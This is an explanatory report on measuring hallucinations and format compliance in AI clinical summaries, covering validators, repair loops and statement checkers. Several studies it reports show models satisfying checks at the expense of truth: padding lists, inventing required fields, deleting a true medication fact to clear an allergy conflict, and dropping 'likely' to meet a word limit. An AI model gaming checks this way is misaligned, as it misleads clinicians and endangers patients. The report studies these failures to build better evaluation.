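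The reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question about whether any inaccuracies came from hallucinated content, and they answered yes for 31% of the AI notes and a fifth of the specialists' notes. Either the specialists invented something in a fifth of their notes, or the reviewers counted some ordinary inference as hallucination. In both cases, the 11-point difference is more informative than the 31% alone. Length may explain part of the difference, since reviewers rated the AI notes less succinct and a longer note has more statements that could be wrong. The census figure of 31.3% is close to the reviewers' 31% only by coincidence, because the census also counted omissions and used a different standard.

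*Accuracy and Safety of an AI Ambient Scribe* reports the opposite result in a working clinic. It applies one set of error categories to AI notes and clinicians' handwritten notes from 49 encounters at Groote Schuur Hospital in South Africa. Moderate-to-severe hallucinations were at least five times as common in the handwritten notes. Clinicians writing by hand during a busy clinic have less time than specialists working from a recording, which could explain much of the difference between the two studies.

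When scoring real notes, a reviewer who has only the recording may also count a true finding as a hallucination, because the clinician in the room sees and feels things that nobody says aloud. An evaluator can avoid this by having the comparison notes written from the recording, as Palm and colleagues did, or by asking clinicians to say their findings aloud during test consultations.

Even a small comparison helps, though it will be imprecise. If reviewers flag 6 of 30 clinician notes, the rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 37%.

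### A standard for the telephone case

The prompt in the telephone case includes the rule "Use only information from the transcript". An evaluator who accepted inferences would reward the model for breaking that rule, so the standard has to be literal about facts, though not about words:

1. The whole transcript is the only source. If the doctor changes the plan during the call, the last version counts.
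2. A statement may use different words for the same fact, including medical terms and generic drug names.
3. A diagnosis, finding, test, drug or piece of advice needs someone to have stated it, however likely it is.
4. Doubt and timing must match. "Likely" has to stay, and a planned test is not a completed one.
5. If the reviewer is unsure, a second clinician decides.
6. An unsupported statement is major if it could change diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. Invented examination findings, allergies, drugs and doses are always major.
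7. The main figure is the share of notes with at least one unsupported statement, reported beside the share with a major one.

The automatic grades in rule 6 save clinicians time, but they are sometimes too severe for a harmless invention. For remote consultations written up as examinations, they match the census grades, which were all critical.

| In the summary | Statements | Verdict | Reason |
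|---|---|---|---|
| 34-year-old woman | 1 | Supported | Stated in the call |
| Burning when passing urine, and passing it more often, for three days | 2 | Supported | Same facts in other words (rule 2) |
| No fever, no back pain, not pregnant | 3 | Supported | Stated in the call |
| Abdomen soft | 1 | Unsupported, major | Nobody examined her (rule 3) |
| Mild tenderness over the bladder | 1 | Unsupported, major | Fits the diagnosis, but nobody found it (rule 3) |
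| No tenderness over the kidneys | 1 | Unsupported, major | "No back pain" is a symptom, not an examination finding (rule 3) |
| Allergies: Not documented | 1 | Supported | Neither speaker mentioned allergies |
| Likely urinary tract infection | 1 | Supported | Keeps the doctor's doubt (rule 4) |
| Nitrofurantoin 100 mg twice daily for three days | 1 | Supported | Drug, dose, frequency and duration all match |

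Three of the 12 statements are unsupported, or 25%. If the reviewer splits the prescription into drug, dose, frequency and duration, there are 15 statements and the rate falls to 20%, although the summary has not changed. If the reviewer counts sentences instead, two of the seven are unsupported, or 29%. The note fails under rule 7 on all three counts.

Under the same rules, "dysuria and frequency" would pass because these are the medical names for her symptoms. "Uncomplicated urinary tract infection" would fail twice, because it drops "likely" and adds "uncomplicated", which a clinician could infer from the lack of fever and pregnancy but the doctor did not say. "Call back if symptoms persist" would fail because the doctor named fever and back pain as the reasons to call. "No known drug allergies" would be a major error. The missing advice to call back is an omission, so it does not count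 as an unsupported statement.

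## Testing constraints by program and repairing failures

A clinician has to judge whether the telephone call supports "Mild tenderness over the bladder", but a short program, called a validator, can count the note's words and check for its four headings. A validator needs no reference report and, for most rules, no source, so it can test every output in almost no computing time and let clinicians concentrate on checking the note's statements.

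### What a validator can check

Shen (2026), in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, describes a typical design, in which a program checks the required fields one at a time. It tests whether the field is present, whether its value has the right type, and whether the value is on a list of permitted values, matches a required pattern or falls within a numeric range. It then returns a list of errors, each with the name of the field and the rule it broke. The same design works for a free-text note if the headings serve as fields and the program also counts words and searches for forbidden phrases.

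| Test | Example rule | Fails | Passes, although wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | At most 50 words | A 62-word note | A 50-word note with an invented examination |
| Required headings | Four headings in a fixed order | "Plan" before "Allergies" | The right headings over the wrong content |
| Permitted values | Smoking status is current, former, never or not recorded | "Ex-smoker" | "Never" for a former smoker |
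| Code pattern | A letter and two digits, then optionally a point and more digits | "ICD I21.0" | I21.0, a heart attack, for a patient with heartburn |
| Numeric range | Temperature from 30 to 45 °C | 385 | 35.8 when the nurse said 38.5 |
| Forbidden phrase | No "Here is the summary" | A note that opens with it | A note that opens "Below is your note" |

A validator should also record whether each heading has text under it, has "Not documented" under it, or is absent. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of how well models extract structured data from documents, distinguishes the same three states. It counts a filled field as a hallucination if the correct answer is empty, and an absent field as an omission if the document has a value for it. Without correct answers, a program can't determine which state is right, but it can select notes for a person to check. For example, if a clinic knows which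 consultations took place by telephone, the program can select every one of those notes that has text under "Examination". Some will contain a temperature that the patient took at home, and the rest probably contain invented findings.

### Compliance rates and a paired test

Compliance per constraint is the share of outputs that meet a given rule, among those to which the rule applies. Evaluators can use it to find which rules to reword. First-pass compliance is the share of outputs that meet every tested rule before any correction. When an output fails, a repair loop tells the model which rule it broke and asks it to try again. Compliance after *k* repairs is the share of outputs that meet every tested rule after at most *k* such attempts. Empty replies and refusals count as failures in all three rates.

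To compare two prompts, an evaluator should run both on the same consultations and look at the notes whose result changed. McNemar's test does this. Suppose *b* notes failed under the old prompt and passed under the new one, and *c* notes did the reverse. If the prompts were equally good, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least this uneven is then

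$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,\,c)} \binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

with a maximum of 1. If the new prompt fixes 12 notes and breaks 3, *p* is 0.035, which is reasonable evidence that it is better. If it fixes 12 and breaks 6, *p* is 0.24, and the difference could easily be chance. Notes that passed twice or failed twice don't enter the calculation.

### Notation errors in three local models

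Shen wrote 320 clinical scenarios from guidelines and textbooks. Three small, locally run models turned each scenario into a structured record with diagnosis and procedure codes, dose units and medication frequencies. When a record failed the validator, the model received the scenario, its output and the list of errors to correct. Each model had up to three repairs per scenario.

| Model | First pass | After one repair | After two repairs | Still failing after three |
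|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.6% | 97.8% | 99.4% | 2 of 320 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.9% | 95.6% | 98.4% | 5 of 320 |
| Gemma2 9B | 89.4% | 97.5% | 99.1% | 3 of 320 |
| All | 89.0% | 97.0% | 99.0% | 10 of 960 |

The third repair fixed nothing. Repair was also cheap, since each scenario needed between 1.11 and 1.20 model calls on average, including the first.

Shen's useful finding is the size of the improvement in compliance, 10 percentage points. Shen also reports McNemar *p*-values below one in ten million and no record that went from compliant to non-compliant, but neither result is informative. The repair loop leaves a record unchanged once it passes, so no compliant record can become non-compliant, and *p* halves with each repaired record. Any such loop that repairs six records will reach *p* = 0.03.

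Shen counted 106 failures, of which 102 (96%) concerned notation. For example, a model wrote BD, the international abbreviation for "twice daily", where the schema required the American BID, or "CPT_74140" where it required the bare procedure code 74140. A lookup table can repair these errors by replacing BD with BID and deleting the "CPT_" prefix. It leaves the rest of the record unchanged, whereas a language model that regenerates the record could alter any part of it.

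These results are limited evidence about zero-shot summaries. Shen's prompt contained two example outputs, so it was not zero-shot, and first-pass compliance might be lower without them. The task was also to fill in a record rather than to write prose under a word limit. Shen did not assess clinical correctness, so the 99.0% measures only format. A well-formed code counts as a success even if it is for the wrong disease or doesn't exist.

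### How many repairs to allow

Software engineering has more data on repair loops. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) allowed up to ten repairs in tools that write, test or translate program code. The first three or four repairs brought most of the gains, and repairs after the fifth to seventh added almost nothing. Shen's models stopped improving sooner, probably because replacing an abbreviation is easier than fixing a program. A limit of two or three repairs therefore seems sensible for a clinical note, with a person taking over after that.

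Kiecker and colleagues also compared two versions of one code-writing tool. The first repair raised the completion rate by about 5% when the original prompt included the tests that the program had to pass, and almost tenfold when the prompt left them out. After that, the two versions improved at about the same pace. A large gain from repair can therefore mean that the original prompt was missing something. Each repair also narrowed the gaps between models, so an evaluator who looks only at final compliance may see little difference between a model that usually follows the prompt and one that needs constant correction.

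### A 75-word limit

Word limits are harder to repair than abbreviations. In the ArchEHR-QA competition, systems answer patients' questions from their hospital notes in at most 75 words. *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Arvan, Haeri and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry built on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The system drafted answers with citations, used them to select the relevant sentences in the note, and wrote a final answer from those sentences. A validator checked length, citations and format. If an answer failed, the system returned it to the model with the specific error.

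The table shows the share of outputs that met every rule by each attempt.

| Cases | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Attempt 5 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 85.9% | 90.9% | 96.1% | 98.1% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Test | 64.3% | 72.8% | 86.2% | 91.1% | 98.1% | 100% |

Word count caused 95% of the errors on the test set. The prompt for the draft answers asked for 70 to 75 words, which leaves almost no margin for a model that cannot count words as it writes. A target of 60 words would probably have prevented many of these failures, though with some loss of detail.

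Arvan and colleagues attribute the lower first-pass rate on the test set to longer notes and unfamiliar questions. They had also adjusted the system on the development cases, so a higher rate on those cases was likely. A clinic should measure first-pass compliance on consultations that nobody used while writing the prompt. It should count consultations as well as outputs. The 701 development outputs come from repeated runs on only 20 cases, and the 470 test outputs from repeated runs on only 47, so a few difficult notes could strongly affect either rate.

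Arvan and colleagues do not explain the last column of the table, "Final." They write that every output complied within five attempts, but about four development outputs and nine test outputs were still failing after attempt 5. Elsewhere they refer to five *correction* attempts. If attempt 1 is the original output, the fifth correction would be a sixth attempt, and "Final" may be its result. A program or a person could also have shortened the remaining outputs. This matters because a model's rewrite carries different risks from a mechanical cut.

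Two other teams in the competition did cut their answers. Irankhah and Fodeh (2026), in *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, removed everything after the 75th word. Hosen, Hussein and colleagues (2026), in *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, did the same and then removed any incomplete final sentence, provided that at least 45 words remained. Otherwise, they kept the incomplete sentence and added a full stop so that it would look complete. Cutting ensures that answers meet the limit, but it can change their meaning, for example by turning "Stop ibuprofen if the pain returns" into "Stop ibuprofen."

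The first three sections of the telephone note contain exactly 50 words, so a program that enforced the 50-word limit by truncating the note would delete the whole plan, including the diagnosis and the antibiotic, and keep the invented examination. The validator would catch this only because another rule forbids empty sections.

### What the loop did not repair

On the 20 development cases, answers from Arvan and colleagues' system were about as long as clinicians' answers (72.7 words against 73.5) but harder to read, at a US school grade level of 13.9 against 10.7. *A 75-Word Limit Shouldn't Take Five Tries*, a blog post about the system, explains that the system tried again whenever an answer was too long but never tested reading level. A validator could also have calculated the grade level and returned an error when it was too high.

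After the competition, Arvan and colleagues tried a three-step version in which the model wrote an answer with no length limit, rewrote it in a clinician's style, and then shortened it. The reading grade fell to 12.5, closing just over two-fifths of the gap, but the system took 9.5 times as long. That delay might be acceptable for a letter sent the next day, but not for a note a doctor wants before the next patient.

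The blog post calls the first-pass rate of 64.3% "the real number" because the later figures reflect the correction system, not the model. This is right for anyone choosing a model or a prompt. But patients and clinicians receive the final text, so the final rate matters to them, as does the number of outputs a person had to finish. An evaluation should report compliance both before and after repair, along with the maximum number of repairs and an account of the outputs that never passed.

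None of these rates measures whether the content is true. Arvan, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *UIC at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, used a loop to correct structure, citations and length in an earlier system based on GPT-4o. A language model compared each claim in the test answers with the evidence and classified 82.0% as supported. No clinician checked these classifications, but if anywhere near 18% of the claims were unsupported, corrected formatting would not indicate that the content is supported.

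### Rules that only a false statement can satisfy

Besides failing to remove false statements, the loop can create them when a rule requires a value that the facts don't provide.

Shen's schema has two safety flags, for allergy checking and drug interaction screening, and the validator accepts only "true" for either. If a model writes "false" because nobody has checked, the validator returns an error, the repair prompt specifies that the value must be "true", and the second output passes. The record then shows that a safety check took place. In the telephone case, where the doctor prescribed an antibiotic without mentioning allergies, this would be a serious false statement, and the next reader would have no reason to doubt it.

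Shen doesn't report how often this happened. The validator puts a "false" flag in the same error category as BD for BID, and the published results break errors down by category, not by field. Some of the 96% of failures attributed to notation may therefore have been accurate answers that the loop overwrote. The solution is to let the flag be "false" or "not recorded", and to send such records to a person. Better still, the software that performs the interaction check should fill in the result instead of the language model.

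An incomplete permitted list causes the same problem. Shen's list of frequencies has several daily options but none for once a week. Methotrexate for arthritis is taken weekly, and taking it daily can be fatal, but the validator would reject "once weekly" and accept "QD" (daily). One of the records that Shen's loop never repaired contained mg/kg/hour, a real unit for infusion rates that was missing from the list of units. Leaving that record unrepaired was safer than changing the unit to "mg", which would have satisfied the validator but made the dose wrong.

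The most direct evidence that repair can make content worse comes from lists with a minimum length. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) asked open-weight models to extract items such as requests from emails and medications from case reports, and set a minimum that was sometimes higher than the number of items in the document. Showing the minimum to eight models raised the share of lists with too many entries from 34.5% to 55.4%. In a smaller test, they returned the validator's error message to the model when a list was too short, as common software libraries do. With Qwen3.5-9B, the share of padded lists rose from 10.0% to 69.0%, and padding became much more common in every other run.

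Most of the extra entries were real text from the document that did not belong in the list. When Qwen was asked for at least three requests from an email that contained one, it returned the request, a sentence of explanation and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan". About half of the added entries would pass a check that their words occur in the source. Similarly, a model prompted for three active problems in a clinical summary could list a childhood illness as current, and a search of the transcript would miss the error because the illness is mentioned there. The check has to test whether the source supports the statement *under that heading*.

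Barali and Paudel found that when software forced the model to meet a minimum number of list items, permission to write "N/A" reduced padded lists from 90.1% to 51.0%. When the minimum was only shown to the models, adding a line that fewer items were acceptable removed the minimum's effect on average, but the models then missed more of the true items. Setting no minimum is safer unless every source is sure to contain enough items.

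The conflict remains even when software forces the format. Some software restricts the model at each step to tokens that the schema allows, so every output passes the structural tests without repair. Usman applied this to five open models, using his posts without visible replies, and allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty value as an answer. In 203 trials, no model used either of these options in any of the three fields that described the missing replies. All five models invented the content of those fields, yet did better on format than a model that refuses.

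A validator can also mark an honest output as a failure. When asked to fill in a support ticket for a call with no transcript, Claude Opus 4.8 ignored Usman's required fields and returned a short, well-formed message with the status "insufficient_data". It filled in every field correctly when the transcript was present, so it was responding to the missing information. Usman did not add a repair loop, but an ordinary one would have rejected that message and prompted the model for the fields again. A validator for clinical notes should recognise such refusals and pass them to a person.

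A model can also satisfy a rule by deleting a true fact. In *Graph Repairs with Large Language Models*, Terdalkar, Bonifati and Mauri (2025) asked six small local models to correct synthetic medical records in which a patient was taking a medicine containing an ingredient they were allergic to. With one way of describing the records, Phi-4 wrongly deleted the fact that the patient took the medicine in all but two cases. With the same description, DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of the six, removed the conflict in 84% of cases but made the correct change in only 38%.

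The 38% is partly a result of the scoring. For genuine ingredients, Terdalkar and colleagues treated the allergy as the mistake. A model could not have known this from the record, and assuming it in a clinic would be dangerous. But Phi-4's deletions are still a warning, because a doctor needs to see a conflict between a prescription and an allergy, and a loop that rewards removing the conflict will hide it.

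### One repair of the telephone note

The telephone note breaks one rule that a program can test, the word limit. Its headings are correct, nothing comes before "History", and no section is empty. The validator therefore returns a single error: "The text has 62 words. The limit is 50." The loop sends this error to the model with the transcript, the original prompt and the note. Suppose the model replies with the text below.

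| Heading | After one repair | Words |
|---|---|---|
| History | 34-year-old woman with a three-day history of burning when passing urine and of passing urine more often. No fever or back pain. Not pregnant. | 24 |
| Examination | Abdomen soft, with mild tenderness over the bladder. No tenderness over the kidneys. | 13 |
| Allergies | Not documented | 2 |
| Plan | Urinary tract infection. Nitrofurantoin 100 mg twice daily for three days. | 11 |

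The new version has exactly 50 words and passes every test in the validator, but it is less accurate than the first. The invented examination remains because no test flagged it. To remove the last extra word, the model deleted "Likely", which turned the doctor's suspicion into a diagnosis. Under the review standard for this case, the number of unsupported statements rose from three out of 12 to four.

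An evaluator who checked the facts only in the first version would miss the new error, so the statement check has to run after the last repair, on the text the clinician will receive. Here it would return two more corrections: nobody examined the patient, and the doctor said "likely". Writing "Not documented" under "Examination" frees 11 words, and restoring "Likely" uses one of them. That leaves room for the advice both versions omitted, "Call back same day if fever or back pain", and adding it brings the note to 49 words.

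This third version goes through the validator again because a factual correction can break a limit. The evaluator records the note as a failure on first-pass compliance and a success after one repair, and separately records that the first version to pass the validator had four unsupported statements.

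## Checking each statement against the source

A statement check looks for the errors that a validator lets through. It splits a summary into single facts and tests each one against the source. DocLens, which scored medical text claim by claim in 2023, is an early example, and newer systems follow much the same steps:

1. Split the summary into statements that each make one claim and make sense on their own.
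2. For each statement, find the passages in the source that bear on it.
3. Compare the statement with those passages and return a verdict: supported, contradicted or not addressed.
4. Count the verdicts, and keep each failed statement together with the passages that failed to support it.

In the repaired telephone note, "Abdomen soft" and the two claims about tenderness get the verdict "not addressed" because nothing in the call bears on them. The note also omits "likely" from the diagnosis, which is harder to classify because the call neither contradicts the diagnosis nor fully supports it. An evaluator has to decide in advance how to count partial support. Under the review standard for this case it counts as a failure, so eight of the 12 statements are supported.

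### Splitting the summary

A program can split a text into sentences, but one sentence may contain three facts, one of them false. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for checking summaries against a patient's whole record. It compares sentences with "atomic claims", short statements that a language model writes to express one fact each. The same summaries yielded about 2.2 times as many atomic claims as sentences.

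Splitting text into sentences worked badly for physicians' own summaries, which are full of fragments, lists and instructions. Of the resulting sentences, 19.8% contained no claim that could be judged true or false. When a language model rewrote the same text as atomic claims, the share was only 0.4%.

Rewriting a summary as separate claims can introduce new errors. One summary listed a chest X-ray, an ECG, CT scans and an echocardiogram, followed by three conditions that the tests had not found. The model paired tests with conditions and produced the claim that the echocardiogram showed no orbital cellulitis, an infection around the eye. An echocardiogram is an ultrasound of the heart, so it could not show this infection. If a checker rejects the claim, the evaluator will count the error against the summary, even though the splitting caused it.

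Splitting a statement too finely can also hide a real error. In another summary, a patient "was intubated due to worsening septic shock", but the doctors had intubated him for a procedure. As separate claims, "He had septic shock" and "He was intubated" would both have passed. VeriFact flagged the error because the claim still included the reason.

Splitting text into statements can easily drop words that express doubt. If the splitter turns "Likely urinary tract infection" into "The patient has a urinary tract infection", the check will raise a false alarm against a correct note. VeriFact also splits the patient's records this way, and losing "likely" there would do more harm, because the record would then seem to support a diagnosis that nobody had confirmed.

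A statement can also lose its heading, so that a reader can't tell whether "Nitrofurantoin" was listed under "Plan" as a drug to give or under "Allergies" as one to avoid. In *Evaluating Robustness of LLM-Based Ambient Scribes for SOAP Note Generation*, Latif, Faisal and colleagues (2026) keep some of this structure by organising the facts from each note according to QNOTE, a scheme for rating clinical notes. A simpler precaution is to tell the splitter to keep the heading, timing, stated cause and any doubt in every statement, and then to read its output for the first dozen notes.

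### Finding the evidence

A consultation transcript is usually short enough for the checker to read in full for every statement. A hospital record is often too long for that, so the system has to pick out the relevant parts.

VeriFact stores each fact from the patient's notes in a database and searches it in two ways. One search compares meanings, so "high blood pressure" can match "hypertension". The other compares words, which suits drug names. Another model then reads the statement alongside each result and ranks the results by relevance. The judge receives the top-ranked facts and the type of note each came from.

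The number of facts retrieved affected accuracy more than any other setting. Agreement with clinicians was still rising at 50 facts per statement, the most that Chung and colleagues' hardware allowed. Searching the patient's whole record also worked better than searching the current admission alone. Both results suggest that some of the remaining errors occur because the search misses a passage that supports the statement, so the judge never receives it. Copied text makes such misses more likely, because one sentence pasted into ten daily notes can fill ten places in the results. VeriFact removes exact duplicates, but a copy with one changed word would remain.

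A search can also return outdated evidence. Suppose a clinician starts a drug on Monday and stops it on Thursday. If the search finds only Monday's note, a summary that lists the drug as current will pass. Even if the search finds both notes, showing the judge their dates may not help much. VeriFact's judge did about equally well whether facts were sorted by date or by relevance, and Chung and colleagues suspect that it made little use of time information. They also warn that an error in an old note stays in the record after a newer note corrects it, and VeriFact treats both the error and the correction as true.

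Negative statements are difficult to check for a different reason. No single passage proves "No history of diabetes" unless somebody asked about it, so when the search finds nothing, a checker applying a literal standard marks the statement "not addressed".

### Entailment models, rules and LLM judges

An entailment model is a small language model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. AlignScore, from 2023, is a widely used example with about 355 million parameters, so it runs on an ordinary computer. It cuts the source into chunks *c* and the summary into *n* sentences *s*, gives every pair a score *a* between 0 and 1, keeps the best chunk for each sentence and averages the results:

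$$\text{AlignScore} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i}\; a(c_i, s_j)$$

Averaging the sentence scores can hide invented sentences. Suppose six of the telephone note's eight sentences score 0.95 and the two invented ones score 0.10. The note averages 0.74, and a faithful note in unusual wording could get the same score, so an evaluator should look at each sentence's score instead. Scoring a sentence by its best single chunk also penalises a true sentence whose evidence lies in two distant parts of the source. The more basic limitation is that an entailment model takes no instructions. Its training fixed what counts as "follows from", so an evaluator can't prompt it to accept generic drug names but reject inferred diagnoses.

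Rule-based checks need even less computation, and they work best on numbers. A program extracts every number and unit from the summary, converts phrases like "a hundred milligrams" to "100 mg", and looks for each in the source. This would catch an invented age or a paracetamol dose half of what was prescribed, unless the wrong figure also appears elsewhere in the source. In the telephone call, "three days" is both how long the patient has had symptoms and how long she should take the antibiotic. If she had been ill for a week and the summary said three days, the program would still find a match in the antibiotic instructions.

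A rule for negation looks for words such as "no", "denies" and "without" near a medical term, and compares the result with the source. It can catch a note that turns "no chest pain" into "chest pain". It has difficulty identifying which symptoms the "no" covers in "no fever or cough but some wheeze", and in a transcript the negation is often a one-word answer to the doctor's question. Neither this rule nor the one for numbers detects "Abdomen soft", which contains no number and no negation.

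An LLM judge can apply the whole review standard because the evaluator writes it into the prompt. It can distinguish a planned test from a completed one and explain each verdict. However, it costs more to run than rules do, and Fox and colleagues found that its verdicts depend heavily on the instruction. It is sensible to use rules to check every number and a judge to check every statement, since fluent wording won't cause a rule to miss a misplaced decimal point.

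A judge may also make the same mistakes as the summariser. VeriFact used one model, Llama 3.1 70B, to write summaries, split them into statements and judge them. Changing the prompt doesn't change what the model learned in training. If it misreads "PE normal" as meaning there was no clot in the lung, it can write the error into the summary and then approve it. A judge from another developer is safer but not independent, because developers train their models on much of the same text. For example, both models can treat a soft abdomen as unremarkable in a patient with a urinary infection.

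Requiring the judge to quote the passage that supports each statement reduces this risk, provided a program confirms that the passage occurs in the source. The source contains nothing the judge could quote for "Abdomen soft". The judge could still quote a real passage that doesn't support the statement, such as "no back pain" for "No tenderness over the kidneys", so someone needs to read a sample of the quotations.

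### Running the summariser again

Resampling methods check statements without searching for evidence. The evaluator runs the same prompt several times, with some randomness in word choice, and flags any statement in the first summary that the others contradict or leave out. SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, is the best-known version. The idea is that facts in the prompt will recur across the summaries, while guesses will vary.

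Comparing repeated runs can catch some invented details. The discharge report that began "year old male" gave the model no basis for an age, so a second run might make the patient 52 instead of 45, and the difference would show that the age was a guess.

Resampling fails to catch an invented statement when the model produces it in every run. Suppose the source doesn't mention the abdomen, but the model has a 95% chance of writing "Abdomen soft" under "Examination" because notes so often contain those words. The chance that five further runs will all include the phrase is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and resampling will then treat it as reliable. Routine inventions are therefore the most likely to go undetected. The model can also repeat the same misreading of the source in every run. Resampling measures how consistently the model produces a statement, and that consistency may come from the source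 or from patterns common in other notes.

The opposite error, doubting a true statement, is common because summaries leave things out. If only two of five runs mention that the patient isn't pregnant, that statement looks doubtful even though it is true. Counting only contradictions between runs avoids this error but misses any invented statement that the other runs don't mention.

Resampling was designed for questions where no source is available. A clinical summary has a source, so comparing each statement with that source is more direct. Resampling also needs five extra runs, which take a long time at a clinic with one graphics card. It is still useful for choosing which notes a clinician should read first, but not for deciding that a note is acceptable.

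### VeriFact against clinicians

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on 100 patients from MIMIC-III, the database that Dua and colleagues used. For each patient, they took the physician's account of the hospital stay and had Llama write another from the notes. They split both accounts into sentences and into atomic claims, which gave 13,290 statements. Three clinicians judged each statement against the record, with more clinicians added for the hardest cases, and the majority verdict counted as correct. The clinicians spent 1,618 hours on this, or nearly two and a half minutes per verdict.

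The table shows VeriFact's best results on the summaries that Llama wrote.

| Unit | Agreement between two clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

The journal version, published in *NEJM AI* in December 2025, reports 93.2% agreement, according to HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026). HLTH compares this with 88.5% for clinicians, and the researchers see it as a sign that automatic checking can be more consistent than manual review.

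That comparison flatters VeriFact. In the preprint, the 88.5% is for atomic claims and the 92.7% is for sentences. On atomic claims alone, the two figures are practically equal. They also measure different things, because the clinicians' figure compares one fallible person with another, while VeriFact's compares it with a verdict that voting has already cleaned up. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, and each clinician is right 94% of the time and makes mistakes independently. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong:

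$$0.94^2 + 0.06^2 \approx 0.89$$

Clinicians who agree with each other on about 89% of claims could each be right on 94%, which is better than VeriFact's 88.8%. For sentences, the same calculation gives a clinician about 92%, roughly the same as VeriFact. These estimates are probably somewhat high because real mistakes cluster on difficult statements. The results are good evidence that VeriFact comes close to a single clinician, but much weaker evidence that it does better.

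A checker can also have high agreement but detect errors poorly, because most statements are true. In one summary that Chung and colleagues print with its verdicts, VeriFact marked 27 of 30 claims as supported. If those verdicts are correct, a program that marked every claim as supported would score 90% while missing all three errors.

The clinicians' verdicts are least reliable on claims that may be unsupported, which is where an evaluator needs them most. Among atomic claims from Llama's summaries that at least one clinician marked "not supported", agreement was 34.0%. When three people split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, which gives 33%, so unanimous verdicts of "not supported" must have been uncommon.

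VeriFact's two negative verdicts are also hard to tell apart. "Not supported" covers contradiction and partial support, while "not addressed" means the record doesn't mention the matter. The distinction is useful in principle because a clinician can correct a contradiction from the record, whereas a fact missing from the record may be invented or new. But in the printed example, VeriFact gave the same reason, that the record did not mention them, for marking a history of cardiomyopathy "not supported" and vomiting "not addressed". Merging the two verdicts raised agreement on physicians' summaries by 10 to 15 points, to about 79%.

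Even that figure is well below the results for Llama's summaries, because many facts in physicians' summaries have no support in MIMIC-III. Dua and colleagues also found such unsupported facts. Chung and colleagues expect a similar drop when a clinician edits a machine draft and adds what the patient has just said. A clinic should therefore run the check before the clinician edits the draft.

Cost is a further obstacle for a small clinic. Llama 3.1 70B needs about 35 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, and Chung and colleagues used a machine with four graphics cards. Their data, released in August 2026 and described in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), may help. The release contains 13,070 statements with verdicts from clinicians and from nine judge models, the smallest with 8 billion parameters. Clinic staff who obtain access can see how a judge that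 fits their own computer compares with clinicians before installing anything.

### What a flag is worth

Two numbers describe a checker better than agreement does. Sensitivity is the share of unsupported statements that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of supported statements that it flags by mistake. How far a clinician can trust a flag also depends on how common errors are. If a share π of statements are unsupported, and the checker has sensitivity *s* and false alarm rate *f*, then

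$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

If 3% of 1,000 statements are unsupported, a checker with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate flags 24 of the 30 unsupported statements and misses six. It also flags 48 or 49 of the 970 supported ones, so only about one in three of its roughly 72 flags is correct. The table shows results for the same checker when the share of unsupported statements is different.

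| Statements unsupported | Errors flagged per 1,000 statements | False alarms per 1,000 statements | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 3% | 24 | 48.5 | 33% |
| 1% | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 50 | 2% |

As summarisers improve, an unchanged checker becomes less useful because a larger share of the errors it flags are false alarms. Duke University's health system ran into this problem with Scout, a tool that answers clinicians' questions from a patient's record. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check the tool's answers on 70 tasks with a modified version of VeriFact, and it reported few errors. They then checked every claim for five patients by hand and found that most of the flagged claims were supported.

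A checker like the one in the example should not decide by itself whether a note passes. A note with 30 statements, all true, would get at least one false alarm with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$$

if false alarms are independent. A clinic that rejected every flagged note would reject about four-fifths of its perfect ones. The flags do better as a reading list. At a 3% error rate, a clinician would look at about two statements per note instead of 30, and the checker would have found four-fifths of the errors.

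A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If another checker with the same accuracy reviewed only the 72 flags, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, it would keep 19 of the 24 real errors and only two or three false alarms. Nearly 90% of the remaining flags would be correct, but the share of all errors found would fall from 80% to 64%. Two language models are unlikely to make unrelated mistakes, so the actual gain would be smaller.

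The share of statements flagged is not an error rate either. In the example the checker flags 7.25% of statements when 3% are wrong. An evaluator who knows *s* and *f* can correct for this:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{share flagged} - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.0725 - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05} = 0.03$$

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of *s* and *f*, which have to come from tests on planted errors or errors that clinicians confirmed.

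### 11.79% and 0.08%

In a preprint posted on medRxiv in August 2026, Bodanki and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights, a chart-summary tool built into the record software of a seven-hospital health system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that an automatic detector split 671 of the tool's summaries into 40,452 facts and flagged 11.79% of them, or about seven in a summary of 60 facts.

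In the Beyond Transcription challenge, teams built models that write a SOAP note directly from a recorded consultation. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (Olev and Alumäe, 2026) describes the winning entries. One of them had a hallucination rate of 0.08%, the lowest of any submission scored.

| | Seven-hospital study | Beyond Transcription entry |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Real patients' records | Synthetic conversations of about nine minutes |
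| Summariser | Commercial product in hospital use | Model fine-tuned on thousands of similar conversations |
| Checker | Purpose-built detector | Gemma 4 31B, comparing claims with the exact transcript |
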